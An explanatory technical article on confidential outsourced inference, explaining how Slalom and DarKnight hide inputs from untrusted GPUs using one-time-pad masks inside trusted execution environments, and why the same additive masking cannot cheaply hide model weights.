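# Why hiding model weights is harder than hiding inputs in outsourced inference

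## What is outsourced inference, and who wants to hide what from whom?

Outsourced inference means running a trained neural network on somebody else's computer. During inference, the network computes an output from an input, such as a photograph or a written prompt, and from its weights, the numbers that training produced. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to building such services, distinguishes three parties: a model owner, who holds the weights; a data owner, who supplies the inputs and reads the outputs; and a service provider, who runs the machines. One company often has two of these roles.

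The model owner may want to hide the weights from the other two parties, and the data owner may want to hide the inputs and outputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims that need separate designs. Both are difficult because a processor ordinarily needs unencrypted weights and inputs to do the arithmetic. Computing on encrypted numbers is possible but slow. On a small eight-layer image classifier, an encrypted system called Gazelle took 3.5 seconds per image, while Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, processed 450 images a second inside secure hardware.

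Most practical designs therefore start from secure hardware. Because this hardware is slow, designers disguise the data and send the heavy arithmetic to a fast accelerator they do not trust, usually a GPU. Slalom showed how to disguise inputs with little overhead, but disguising weights has turned out to be much harder.

### Linear layers

A network is a chain of steps. In a linear layer, the network multiplies a vector x of m numbers by a fixed matrix W, which has m rows and n columns and holds the layer's weights. The result is the vector xW of n numbers. Every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer takes m × n multiplications. The vectors that pass from one layer to the next are called activations.

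Non-linear steps come between the linear layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without these steps, the whole chain would be equivalent to one matrix multiplication, but they need little computation because they process each number only a few times. In Llama-3.2-3B, the language model that *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference, one linear layer turns a vector of 3,072 numbers into one of 8,192. This takes about 25 million multiplications for each token, or word fragment. The non-linear step that follows has only 8,192 numbers to process.

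Linear steps also take up most of the computation in older image networks. Tramèr and Boneh found that the non-linear steps take about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, a standard image classifier. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) report in *Soter* that convolutions take 93.5% in the related VGG19. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image, and a programmer can rewrite it as a matrix multiplication.

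Language models add a complication because their attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, multiplies activations by activations. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that these products grow with the square of the text's length but contain no weights. The weights that the model owner wants to hide are in the linear layers.

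### Secure hardware and its limits

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor. The hardware prevents the operating system, and therefore the machine's administrator, from reading the TEE's memory or altering its computation. The TEE can also produce a signed proof of which code it is running, so a remote user or model owner can check the code before sending secrets. Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV and, on phones, Arm's TrustZone all provide TEEs. Researchers who study masking generally assume these protections hold and leave timing and other side-channel attacks to a separate literature.

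Memory used to be the tightest limit. Most older SGX chips reserved 128 or 256 MB, and Intel says programs could use about 96 MB of the 128. VGG16 takes about 500 MB, so the processor had to keep swapping encrypted pages in and out. For servers, Intel now gives a maximum of 512 GB per processor socket and 1 TB on a two-socket machine, though some recent chips are still limited to 64 or 128 GB.

On phones, published figures for TrustZone's secure memory vary. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) puts it at 3 to 5 MB at most, while *LEAP* (2021) gives 16 MB for all protected applications together under OP-TEE, a popular open-source system. The figures can differ because, as *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) explains, TrustZone itself sets no limit. The system fixes the split between secure and ordinary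 memory when the phone starts, and the secure share tends to be small because ordinary apps need the rest.

A language model does not fit into such a share. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 7.5 GB when each is stored in 8 bits, and *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives 24 GB as the most memory in any ordinary smartphone. Claiming secure memory only when the model runs is slow, because TrustZone protects only a few regions and each must be physically contiguous. On a 16 GB test board with half its memory in use, Wu and colleagues needed 6.44 seconds to assemble 8 GB of contiguous memory.

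Most TEEs are also slow because they run on general-purpose processors. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) notes that these processors lack a GPU's throughput for matrix multiplication and add overhead when moving data in and out of trusted memory. Tramèr and Boneh ran the small image network MobileNet at 16 images a second in an SGX enclave (Intel's name for the protected area) and at 900 on a GPU. On phone-class hardware, Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needed 30.06 seconds of computation to read a 128-token prompt on the processor inside TrustZone, and 1.94 seconds on the neural processing unit (NPU) outside it.

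The penalty may be smaller on current servers. Batan Arachchige and colleagues found that running a language model of 3 or 4 billion parameters entirely inside Intel TDX took almost twice as long as splitting the work between the TEE and an untrusted GPU. Slalom's speed-up in 2018, with privacy and a check on the GPU's answers, was 4 to 11 times. The models and machines differ too much for a strict comparison, but a designer who uses an untrusted GPU today can't count on gains as large as Slalom's.

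### Masks, one-time pads and integers modulo a prime

To use the accelerator without showing it x, the secure hardware adds a mask: a vector r of secret random numbers, as long as x. The accelerator receives x + r and multiplies it by W. Because the layer is linear,

(x + r)W = xW + rW,

and the secure hardware subtracts the correction term rW to get the answer it wanted. (Slalom computes rW before the input arrives.)

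How well x + r hides x depends on the kind of number. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the mask r is a real number drawn evenly between 0 and 10. If the accelerator receives 10.6, that value reveals that x is at least 0.6. A wider range makes such leaks rarer but never rules them out, and the range can't be infinite because no even distribution over all the real numbers exists. Large masks also reduce precision. Computers usually approximate real numbers with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which carry 24 significant binary digits, so adding a mask of ten million to 0.73 gives 10,000,001, and subtracting the mask gives 1 instead of 0.73.

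Integers modulo p avoid both problems. This arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to p − 1, and sums that pass p − 1 wrap round to 0. If the mask r is drawn uniformly from all p values, then for any x, each possible sum c arises from exactly one mask, r = c − x, and so has probability 1/p. The accelerator therefore receives a uniformly random number that is independent of x, and the secure hardware can remove the mask without rounding. This method is called the one-time pad. Each number in the vector needs its own mask, and no mask can be reused, because if two inputs x and x′ share r, the accelerator can subtract one message from the other to get x − x′.

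The pad would work modulo any whole number, but Slalom's test for wrong answers from the accelerator relies on every number except zero having an inverse. This holds when the modulus is prime, because the integers modulo a prime form a finite field.

Neural networks compute with fractions, so the secure hardware must first turn them into integers, a step called quantisation. Tramèr and Boneh multiply each input and weight by 2^8 = 256, round to the nearest integer, and work modulo the prime p = 2^24 − 3 = 16,777,213. An input of 0.7314 becomes 187 and a weight of −0.25 becomes −64. With a mask of 9,000,000, the accelerator receives 9,000,187 and multiplies it by −64 modulo p. The secure hardware subtracts 9,000,000 × (−64), also modulo p, which leaves −11,968. Both factors were scaled by 256, so it divides the product by 256 once to return to that scale and rounds to −47, which represents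 −47/256, or about −0.184. The true product is −0.183. The prime must be larger than any value the network produces, or genuine results would wrap round too.

Rounding reduced accuracy only slightly on image networks, from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16 and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet-50, a deeper classifier. Batan Arachchige and colleagues report that rounding is a larger problem for language models, so they keep floating-point numbers. Their masks are random noise calibrated to differential privacy, a standard that sets an adjustable limit on how much the accelerator's observations can depend on the input. The noise must be small enough that rounding errors don't spoil the output. Their system is more accurate than Slalom adapted to the same models and up to 43% faster, but it lacks the exact guarantee of a one-time pad.

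### Perfect and computational secrecy

That exact guarantee is called perfect, or information-theoretic, secrecy. What the accelerator sees is statistically independent of the secret: for any two secrets s and s′ and any observation v, the probability of v given s equals the probability of v given s′. Even unlimited computing power does not help, because the observations contain no information about the secret. A true one-time pad needs a fresh random number for each number it hides, and one image passing through VGG16 brings about 9.1 million numbers into the linear layers.

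Slalom, like most working systems, saves on this with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret seed into a long stream of numbers that looks random. This provides computational secrecy, meaning that the accelerator could learn something about x only by distinguishing the generator's stream from true randomness, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. To prove this, Tramèr and Boneh first consider the protocol with truly random masks, where the accelerator's observations have the same distribution for any two inputs. They then replace those masks with the generator's output. If the accelerator could now tell the two inputs apart, it could also be used to distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which would contradict the assumption that the generator is secure.

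The gap between the two kinds of secrecy is narrow for inputs, because anyone who distrusts the generator can replace its output with truly random numbers, which take more storage.

### The user's secret and the owner's secret

In the first setting, a user sends private data to a cloud whose operator owns the model or at least knows it. The standard example is a person typing medical questions into a chatbot. The adversary is the operator, who already has W and wants x. Hiding only the prompt would not be enough, because the operator could reconstruct it from the activations. Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained an attack model that rebuilt prompts with almost 80% accuracy from the unmasked vectors that a TEE would send to the GPU. Slalom and the later system DarKnight both belong to this setting. Shen and colleagues observe that DarKnight aims to protect the users' data and not the model.

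In the second setting, a model owner ships a private model to a device or a partner, and whoever runs that machine is the adversary. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, list reasons for shipping the model: companies want to process confidential records on their own premises, cars and robots cannot wait for a distant server, and phones now have chips fast enough to run a model locally. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add a non-commercial reason for keeping the weights secret, which is that the theft of a model with dangerous capabilities would itself be a hazard. They cite a security report from the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing, meaning computation inside TEEs, for such models.

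Unprotected model weights are easy to steal. On phones and similar devices, the processor and the accelerator usually share one pool of memory. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) copied the weights of three networks, byte for byte, from the shared memory of a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer, using ordinary administrator rights and no software flaw.

A device operator trying to learn the weights has more to work with than a cloud trying to learn a user's input. Each input is new and the cloud sees it once, whereas the weights stay the same through every query and the operator can watch for months. The operator can usually submit inputs too. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker that records every disguised version of the weights that leaves the TEE, queries the model to label a small set of examples, and knows the public model that the owner fine-tuned on private data.

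### What the formal definitions demand

Tramèr and Boneh define an outsourcing scheme for a network F as two procedures, Preproc and Outsource. Preproc runs before any input exists and produces stored data st. Outsource is the online exchange between a client C, which holds F, the input x and st, and a server S. In Slalom, the secure hardware is the client and the accelerator is the server. The server's view is everything it sees during the exchange.

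*Input privacy.* For any network F, any two inputs x and x′, and any server S* limited to probabilistic polynomial-time computation, the views of S* in

Outsource⟨C(F, x, st), S*(F)⟩ and Outsource⟨C(F, x′, st), S*(F)⟩

are computationally indistinguishable.

*Model privacy with respect to the server.* For any two networks F and F′ from the same family, the views of S* in

Outsource⟨C(F, x, st), S*⟩ and Outsource⟨C(F′, x, st), S*⟩

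are indistinguishable.

A family might be all networks of a given size, so the server may learn the size and nothing else. The notation also records who knows what. In the first definition the server receives F as an input of its own, and in the second it does not. Slalom's accelerator multiplies by W directly, so it must hold W, and Tramèr and Boneh write plainly that Slalom does not provide privacy of the second kind. (They do claim "model privacy" in one corollary, but there they mean that the remote user learns nothing about the cloud's model.)

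The client's online work must also take less computation than evaluating F. Without this condition, secure hardware could satisfy both definitions by running the whole network itself and sending the accelerator nothing.

Research on the second setting often aims for weaker guarantees. Shen and colleagues aim for semantic security, meaning that a computationally limited attacker cannot derive significant information about the weights from what it observes, but they exclude whatever the model's answers reveal. Zhou and colleagues use a practical test, in which the attacker wins by building a substitute model whose accuracy comes within a set margin of the original's. A scheme could pass that test and still leak a lot about W, for instance if the leaked information didn't help any of the attacks that had been tried. Under Tramèr and Boneh's definition, any leak that an efficient attacker could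 detect counts as a failure. "Protected" can refer to any of these standards, so the first thing to check in a paper that uses the word is which one applies.

### Accelerators with their own protected memory

Designers use masking because they do not trust the accelerator, but since NVIDIA's Hopper generation, some GPUs can be part of the TEE. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how such a GPU works with an Intel or AMD processor that has its own TEE. The two establish a shared secret key and encrypt all data that passes between them. The GPU decrypts the data inside protected memory that the machine's owner cannot read. Weights and inputs are then unencrypted where the GPU multiplies them and hidden everywhere else, so no mask is needed.

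According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, this runs at up to 98% of unprotected speed on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips, and one Rubin system puts 72 GPUs inside a single protected domain. A cloud with such hardware has little need for masking. The same is true for some cases in the second setting, since NVIDIA's customers already use Blackwell GPUs to keep proprietary weights secret on other companies' premises.

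Only some hardware supports this protection. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and a server edition of the RTX Pro 6000 for confidential containers, which are one way of packaging protected work. It lists none of the GeForce cards found in home computers. NVIDIA's small desktop machine, the DGX Spark, does not support confidential computing even though it has a Blackwell chip, according to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Phone manufacturers leave the NPU outside the secure world, largely because its driver is hard to move between the secure and normal worlds.

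There are alternatives to masking even there. Wang and colleagues have TrustZone and the ordinary system take turns using the NPU, which on average delayed a model's first token by 5% to 28% compared with an unprotected version. Naskar proposes a circuit that decrypts weights on their way into the accelerator, but it has not yet been manufactured.

All these alternatives require trust in the accelerator or the circuits around it, and the adversary in the second setting may have physical access to the device. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's guarantee does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, and Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt it. A masking scheme still requires trust in the TEE that stores its seeds, but not in the GPU or NPU, so it may suit the many machines whose accelerators have no protection of their own.

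## How do Slalom and DarKnight hide inputs, and why do they leave the weights visible?

Slalom and DarKnight both hide an input vector x from the accelerator by adding random numbers r to it. This adds an extra term, rW, to the answer, where W is the weight matrix, and both methods must later remove it. In Slalom, the secure hardware computes rW before the input arrives. *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) instead has several accelerators compute it without revealing r to any of them. Both methods need accelerators that hold W, so the weights stay visible to them.

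### Slalom, layer by layer

Tramèr and Boneh treat a network as n linear layers with matrices W₁ to Wₙ, each followed by a non-linear step such as ReLU. In the offline phase, the secure hardware (an SGX enclave in their experiments) draws a random mask rᵢ for each layer, of the same length as the layer's input, and computes the correction term uᵢ = rᵢWᵢ. It can do this before any user sends an input, because it chooses rᵢ itself and Wᵢ does not change.

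When an input x₁ arrives, the enclave and the accelerator repeat the same exchange for each layer i:

1. The enclave sends xᵢ + rᵢ.
2. The accelerator returns (xᵢ + rᵢ)Wᵢ.
3. The enclave subtracts uᵢ, which leaves xᵢWᵢ, and checks that the accelerator computed correctly.
4. The enclave applies the non-linear step, and the result is xᵢ₊₁, the input to the next layer.

For a toy layer, let p = 101, with numbers above 50 standing for negative ones, so that 84 means −17. Let x = (3, 5) and r = (40, 90), and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, −4). Offline, the enclave computes rW = (170, −320), which is (69, 84) modulo 101. Online, it sends x + r = (43, 95) to the accelerator, which multiplies this by W and gets (181, −337), or (80, 67) modulo 101. The enclave subtracts (69, 84) and gets (11, −17), which equals xW.

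ReLU turns that into (11, 0). For the next layer, the enclave adds a new mask, say (7, 62), and the accelerator receives (18, 62), which doesn't reveal that one of the activations is zero. The accelerator's outputs reveal nothing more to it, since it computed them from W and a masked vector it already had.

The enclave has to take the activations back after every linear layer because it can't remove the mask after a non-linear step. ReLU(x + r) − ReLU(r), for example, is generally not ReLU(x). VGG16 has 16 linear layers, so a single image needs 16 round trips. That would be far too slow over the internet, so Slalom relies on the enclave and the GPU being in the same machine.

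### Why each mask works only once

If two inputs share a mask r, the operator can subtract one masked vector from the other to get the difference between the inputs. If he also uses the service as a customer, he can subtract his own input from its masked vector to get r, then recover every other input under the same mask. He may also be able to read part of r without submitting anything. For example, where a photograph has a black border, x is zero, so the message x + r equals r.

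Slalom therefore uses a fresh mask for every layer of every query. The masks take almost no storage because the enclave can regenerate them from a short seed. Getting a correction term rW from the seed, however, requires regenerating r and multiplying it by W again, so the enclave encrypts the correction terms and stores them outside, in ordinary memory or on disk, until it needs them. For VGG16, they come to 13.6 million numbers per image, or about 54 MB at four bytes each, so a thousand images would require about 54 GB.

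Language models use up stored masks and corrections with every token. Batan Arachchige and colleagues keep a "noise bank" of them for Llama-3.2-3B and use each entry once. The model has 28 blocks, each with two linear layers that each produce 8,192 numbers, and a final layer that produces a score for each of 128,256 possible tokens. At four bytes per number, the corrections for these layers alone take about 2.3 MB per generated token, so an 800-token answer uses nearly 2 GB. They left one large layer in each block inside the secure hardware, partly because its share of the noise bank was too big.

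### What the offline phase costs

Computing rW takes as many multiplications as computing xW, since r is as long as x and W is the same matrix. Slalom has to compute rW inside the secure hardware for every query. Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that the GPU can't help because it would need r, and could then unmask x.

The slow hardware is therefore no less busy than before. For VGG16, the corrections amount to about 98.5% of the network's computation, since only the non-linear steps need none. Suppose the enclave computes them at the speed at which it would run the layers themselves. The offline phase then takes about 98.5% of the time needed to run the whole network in the enclave, and the online phase, which was 10.7 times faster than that baseline, adds about 9%. In total, the enclave works some 8% longer per image than if it had never used the GPU. (The true figure may be lower,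 because the enclave could prepare many corrections in one go and load each matrix only once.)

The user doesn't have to wait for most of this work. Tramèr and Boneh say this is useful when data arrives at irregular intervals but needs fast processing once it arrives. A hospital that sends its scans in the morning could use masks prepared overnight. A service with a constant queue would soon run out of masks, and could then answer only as fast as the enclave produced new corrections.

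Without the offline phase, the method is too slow to be practical. When Saini and colleagues had an SGX enclave compute its corrections while the user waited, Llama 3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token. It took 3.61 seconds when the enclave instead recombined a few stored masks, but the researchers then broke the security of that shortcut.

### DarKnight's mixtures

DarKnight avoids the stored corrections by masking several inputs together. The secure hardware mixes K inputs and one random vector r into K + 1 encodings and sends each encoding to a different accelerator. All the accelerators multiply by the same W, and the secure hardware unmixes the results.

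With K = 2 there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three encodings. The real scheme draws new secret coefficients at random for every batch, but simple ones make the algebra easier to follow:

e₁ = x₁ + x₂ + r
e₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + r
e₃ = 2x₁ + x₂ + r

The three accelerators return e₁W, e₂W and e₃W. Because multiplication by W is linear, each answer is the same mixture of x₁W, x₂W and rW. The secure hardware therefore has three equations in three unknowns, and here the solution takes one subtraction each:

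x₁W = e₃W − e₁W
x₂W = e₂W − e₁W

For single numbers modulo 101, let x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5, r = 40 and W = 2. The encodings are 48, 53 and 51, and the accelerators return 96, 5 and 1. The subtractions give 1 − 96 = −95 ≡ 6 and 5 − 96 = −91 ≡ 10, which are 3 × 2 and 5 × 2.

The secure hardware never computes rW, because the accelerators have already done that multiplication with r hidden inside the mixtures. It could solve for rW as 3e₁W − e₂W − e₃W, but it doesn't need the value. Masking adds one multiplication by W for every K inputs, so the accelerators do 50% more work than without masking when K = 2 and 25% more when K = 4.

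In general, the coefficients form a (K + 1) × (K + 1) matrix A. If X has the inputs and r as its columns, the encodings are the columns of XA, and the secure hardware recovers the results by multiplying the returned columns by the inverse of A. This takes little computation because A is small. For a layer with 1,000 input values and 1,000 output values and K = 2, mixing takes 9,000 multiplications and unmixing takes 6,000, even with arbitrary coefficients, while running the layer directly on both inputs would take 2 million.

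In DarKnight, each accelerator sees only one encoding, which on its own hides the inputs as a one-time pad would. The arithmetic is modulo the prime 2²⁵ − 39, so a uniformly random mask r stays uniformly random after multiplication by any non-zero coefficient.

### Why the accelerators must not collude

All three encodings contain the same mask r, so an accelerator that obtained a second encoding could combine it with its own to cancel r. In the example, if accelerators 1 and 2 shared their encodings, they could compute e₂ − e₁, which equals x₂.

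Keeping the coefficients secret makes it harder for colluding accelerators to cancel the noise, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the noise r has coefficient c₁ in one encoding and c₂ in another. Wherever both inputs are zero, the encodings are c₁r and c₂r, so their ratio is always c₁/c₂. Zeros are common in dark parts of images and in activations after ReLU, so two colluding accelerators could look for a ratio that keeps recurring. They could then use it to cancel r everywhere, leaving a noise-free mixture of the two inputs.

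Hashemi and colleagues offer a defence, which is to use more noise. To withstand any group of up to M accelerators that pool what they see, the secure hardware mixes in M independent random vectors and uses K + M accelerators, plus one more if it wants to check the answers. With two inputs and protection against any pair, that makes four accelerators, or five with checking. (The coefficients also have to be such that no combination of M encodings cancels all the noise. The paper asks only that the matrix of noise coefficients have full rank, which isn't quite enough, since a full-rank matrix can still contain a column of zeros and so leave one encoding with no noise at all. Random coefficients modulo a large prime almost never fail in this way.)

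No amount of noise protects DarKnight's inputs if all the accelerators collude, and the paper excludes this case from its privacy guarantee. It assumes that an intruder has compromised some of a cloud's machines but that the provider as a whole is honest. For customers who want more assurance, it suggests renting GPUs in different regions or from different providers. Slalom does not need this assumption, because it keeps inputs private even if its accelerator records every message and passes it to anyone. DarKnight's input privacy is therefore weaker than Slalom's against an operator who controls every GPU.

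The earlier *DarKnight* paper (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2020) used a single GPU, which received all K + 1 encodings. It used real numbers and Gaussian noise instead of modular arithmetic, and claimed to leak less than one bit about a one-megapixel image. That claim scales up a bound for a single number, but all the pixels in a batch share the same coefficients. A GPU that holds several encodings can therefore compare them at the dark pixels and cancel the noise, just as colluding accelerators could. The 2021 version prevents this by giving each GPU at most one encoding, as long as the GPUs really are separate.

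### Training

Slalom cannot be used to train a network, because training changes W after every batch and makes every stored correction rW unusable. Tramèr and Boneh left this as an open problem, and DarKnight was developed mainly to solve it. DarKnight stores no corrections, so W can change between batches as long as every accelerator has the same new version.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. For each input xᵢ, the network computes an error signal δᵢ at each layer, and the change to the weights depends on the sum of the products of δᵢ with xᵢ. The inputs must stay hidden here too. The useful fact is that training needs only the sum over the batch and not the separate products. With the encodings from the example,

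δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ = δ₁e₃ + δ₂e₂ − (δ₁ + δ₂)e₁.

Each accelerator computes one of the three products on the right from the encoding it already holds, and the secure hardware adds them with the proper signs, which cancels the noise.

DarKnight sends the error signals to the accelerators unmasked, so the one-time-pad argument for the encodings doesn't cover them. Hashemi and colleagues argue that these signals contain no sensitive information about the inputs, but that claim seems too strong. With the loss function that most classifiers use, the error signal at the last layer is the difference between the network's prediction and the correct label, so it reveals the label.

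### How much faster they were

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop processor, an Intel Core i7-6700 with SGX, and an NVIDIA Titan Xp GPU. Hashemi and colleagues tested DarKnight on a slightly newer Intel E-2174G, also with SGX, and GeForce GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. Both teams compared their system with running the whole network inside the enclave.

| System | Network | Task | Speed-up with inputs hidden | Speed-up with answers also checked |
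|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | VGG16 | inference | 13.0× | 10.7× |
| Slalom | MobileNet, simplified | inference | 5.0× | 4.1× |
| Slalom | ResNet, five sizes | inference | not given | 4.4× to 9.0× |
| DarKnight | VGG16 | inference | 15× | 13× |
| DarKnight | VGG16 | training | over 8× | not given |
| DarKnight | ResNet-50 | training | 4.2× | not given |
| DarKnight | MobileNetV2 | training | 2.2× | not given |

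Slalom's figures, including its headline speedup of 4 to 11 times, count only the online phase. The ResNet figures come from a preliminary program that performed all the necessary operations but used improperly constructed correction terms, so they are evidence of speed but not of a working private system. MobileNet gains least because its designers had already removed most of the multiplications, leaving less work to send to the GPU.

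DarKnight's average speedups were 12.5 times for inference and 6.5 times for training. The training figures in the table average about 5, and they are for K = 2 and three GPUs, with the enclave and the GPUs taking turns. The 6.5 presumably refers to a faster version in which the enclave prepares the next batch while the GPUs are still busy. Hashemi and colleagues emulated the connection to separate GPUs with a 40-gigabit network switch, and links between different cloud providers could well be slower.

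On VGG16 inference, DarKnight was 30% faster than Slalom, or 45% faster with checking, because the enclave no longer had to fetch and decrypt stored corrections. These figures may leave out the time needed to send encodings to several accelerators, since the 2020 paper reports the same figures from its single-GPU machine.

All these gains came partly from a slow baseline. VGG16 did not fit into the enclaves' protected memory, so the baseline spent much of its time swapping pages. When Tramèr and Boneh ran the same VGG16 test on the same processor outside SGX, the speed-up from private and checked outsourcing was 8.1 times instead of 10.7. Enclave memory also limited DarKnight itself, since mixing more than four images at a time overflowed the memory and slowed it down.

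The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time. When DarKnight trained VGG16, the linear layers, which ran on the GPU, took 4% of the time, the non-linear steps took half, and mixing, unmixing and moving data took the rest. A faster GPU would therefore barely have helped either system. Three unprotected GPUs trained the same networks 24 to 41 times faster than DarKnight did.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues found a similar pattern on Intel TDX in 2026. Adding and removing their masks made inference only 8% to 9% slower than the same split between TEE and GPU without masks, but the masked system still took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU because so much of the work stayed in the TEE. When the corrections for an input mask are precomputed, masking now accounts for only a small part of online inference time. Rounding to integers is a bigger problem. When the team adapted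 Slalom to Llama-3.2-3B, none of 100 answers matched the original model's word for word, although the meaning usually stayed close.

### Why the weights are visible

Neither system tries to hide the weights, and both papers say so. Tramèr and Boneh compare five approaches to outsourcing in a table with separate columns for hiding the model from the client and from the server. Only running the whole network inside the enclave hides it from the server, so Slalom does not. They write that Slalom outperforms this enclave-only baseline when the server has access to the model, either because the server's owner also owns the model or because the model is public.

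Slalom's problem description allows for a model that belongs to the user, and its discussion of training notes that users might require hidden weights, which Slalom does not attempt to provide. The weights are left visible because Slalom focuses on a setting where a cloud company runs its own model on a customer's data and so already has the weights.

In that setting the visible weights do the user no harm either, because x + r is random whatever W may be.

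DarKnight also leaves the weights visible, in a setting where this does more harm. Its typical client wants to train a model on private data in someone else's cloud. The system loads the initial weights where the GPUs can read them, then sends the GPUs the weight changes after each batch. The client's images stay hidden, but the cloud ends up with the finished model. Hashemi and colleagues put server-side model privacy outside their scope, and the 2020 version explicitly assumes that the adversary can read the model's parameters.

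The 2021 paper mentions one remedy, adding central differential privacy. This limits how much a trained model reveals about the individual examples it learned from, but it would not keep the weights secret, because a GPU that multiplies by W would still have W.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues still assumed in 2026 that the adversary knows the weights, and for a commercial chatbot this is simply true.

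### What would happen without W on the accelerator

If Slalom hid W from the accelerator, the secure hardware would still have W, so it could draw its masks and compute rW offline, and it could still apply the non-linear steps. But the accelerator could no longer compute (x + r)W, which is the online step that makes outsourcing worthwhile. If the secure hardware did this multiplication itself, it could multiply x directly without a mask, but nearly all of VGG16's computation would then run on the slow processor while the user waits.

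The designer could give the accelerator a disguised matrix W′ instead of W. The secure hardware could still compute rW′ offline and subtract it from the accelerator's result. This would remove the input mask but leave xW′ instead of the correct result, xW.

DarKnight has the same problem. Its unmixing works for any matrix, as long as all the accelerators use the same one. If they all hold W′, the secure hardware recovers x₁W′ and x₂W′ exactly, but this brings it no closer to x₁W and x₂W. Giving each accelerator a different disguised matrix would break the unmixing. With K = 2, the three answers would be mixtures of nine unknown vectors (x₁, x₂ and r, each multiplied by three different matrices), which three equations cannot determine. Training would need further changes, because the GPUs could no longer update their own visible copies of the weights.

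If Slalom or DarKnight added a mask to the weights W to get W′, the secure hardware would have to recover xW from xW′ while the user waits, because the correction depends on the input x.

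## Why does the same trick fail for weights?

To hide weights the way Slalom hides inputs, the secure hardware would draw a mask U, a secret random matrix as large as W, and give the accelerator W + U. For an input x, the accelerator returns

x(W + U) = xW + xU,

and the secure hardware subtracts the correction term xU. Slalom's correction term rW, for an input mask r, takes the same number of multiplications, since both multiply a vector of m numbers by an m × n matrix. But the secure hardware can compute rW before anyone sends an input. It can compute xU only while the user waits, because x comes from the user or from the previous layer.

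Computing xU takes as much work as computing xW, so secure hardware that could compute xU fast enough could compute xW directly and wouldn't need an accelerator. Zhou and colleagues call a dense random mask on the weights "self-defeating" for this reason. Additive masks remain popular for activations, where this problem doesn't arise. For example, *MirageNet* (2026), a system for protecting models on users' devices, adds a random mask K to the activations of a convolutional network and computes the correction, the convolution of K with W, in advance.

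### An example modulo 7

Let W have the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), and let x = (4, 6). Without any mask, xW = (24, 34), which is (3, 6) modulo 7.

Let the input mask be r = (5, 2). Before the input arrives, the secure hardware computes rW = (19, 15) ≡ (5, 1) and stores it. When x arrives, the secure hardware sends x + r = (9, 8) ≡ (2, 1) to the accelerator, which multiplies it by W and returns (8, 7) ≡ (1, 0). The secure hardware then subtracts the stored (5, 1) to get (−4, −1) ≡ (3, 6), which is xW.

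Let the weight mask U have the rows (6, 2) and (4, 3). Before the input arrives, the secure hardware computes W + U, which has the rows (2, 3) and (6, 1), and gives it to the accelerator. When x arrives, the accelerator returns x(W + U) = (44, 18) ≡ (2, 4). The secure hardware now has to compute xU = (48, 26) ≡ (6, 5). Subtracting this from (2, 4) gives (−4, −1) ≡ (3, 6) again.

| Mask | Product | Value modulo 7 | Who computes it | Possible before x arrives? |
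|---|---|---|---|---|
| r on the input | rW | (5, 1) | secure hardware | yes |
| r on the input | (x + r)W | (1, 0) | accelerator | no |
| U on the weights | x(W + U) | (2, 4) | accelerator | no |
| U on the weights | xU | (6, 5) | secure hardware | no |

The secure hardware does two additions and two subtractions online with the input mask, but four multiplications with the weight mask, as many as it would need to compute xW without the accelerator.

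In an example this small, the secure hardware could compute xU in advance for all 49 possible inputs and look up the right one. A real layer has far too many possible inputs for that. Storing corrections only for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) wouldn't avoid the multiplication either. Those corrections are the rows of U, and combining them for an input such as (4, 6), by adding four times the first to six times the second, is the same as multiplying x by U.

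### The correction at full size

Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has layers that turn 14,336 numbers into 4,096. Each of these layers has 14,336 × 4,096 weights, so computing xU takes about 58.7 million multiplications per token. Masking the input to the same layer requires the secure hardware to add 14,336 numbers and subtract 4,096 stored ones.

Using a dense weight mask over a whole model would cancel the gain from the fast chip. On the phone-class hardware in Wu and colleagues' test, the processor inside TrustZone would still spend about 30 seconds on each 128-token prompt, because it would do the same multiplications with U in place of W. Longer prompts don't help, since each token needs its own correction. The secure hardware would also have to store U, which is as large as W, or regenerate it from a seed each time.

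The secure hardware can do some work in advance when a matrix is fixed, and Slalom's test for wrong answers relies on this. The secure hardware draws a secret vector s and computes Ws once. When the accelerator returns y as the value of xW, the secure hardware checks whether y · s equals x · (Ws), which takes m + n multiplications, or 18,432 for this layer. Tramèr and Boneh reuse the same s for many inputs. Storing Us would similarly let the secure hardware compute (xU) · s, a weighted sum of the numbers in the correction term, with only 14,336 multiplications. But it needs all 4,096 numbers separately, so it would have to store 4,096 products like Us, which together would be as large as U.

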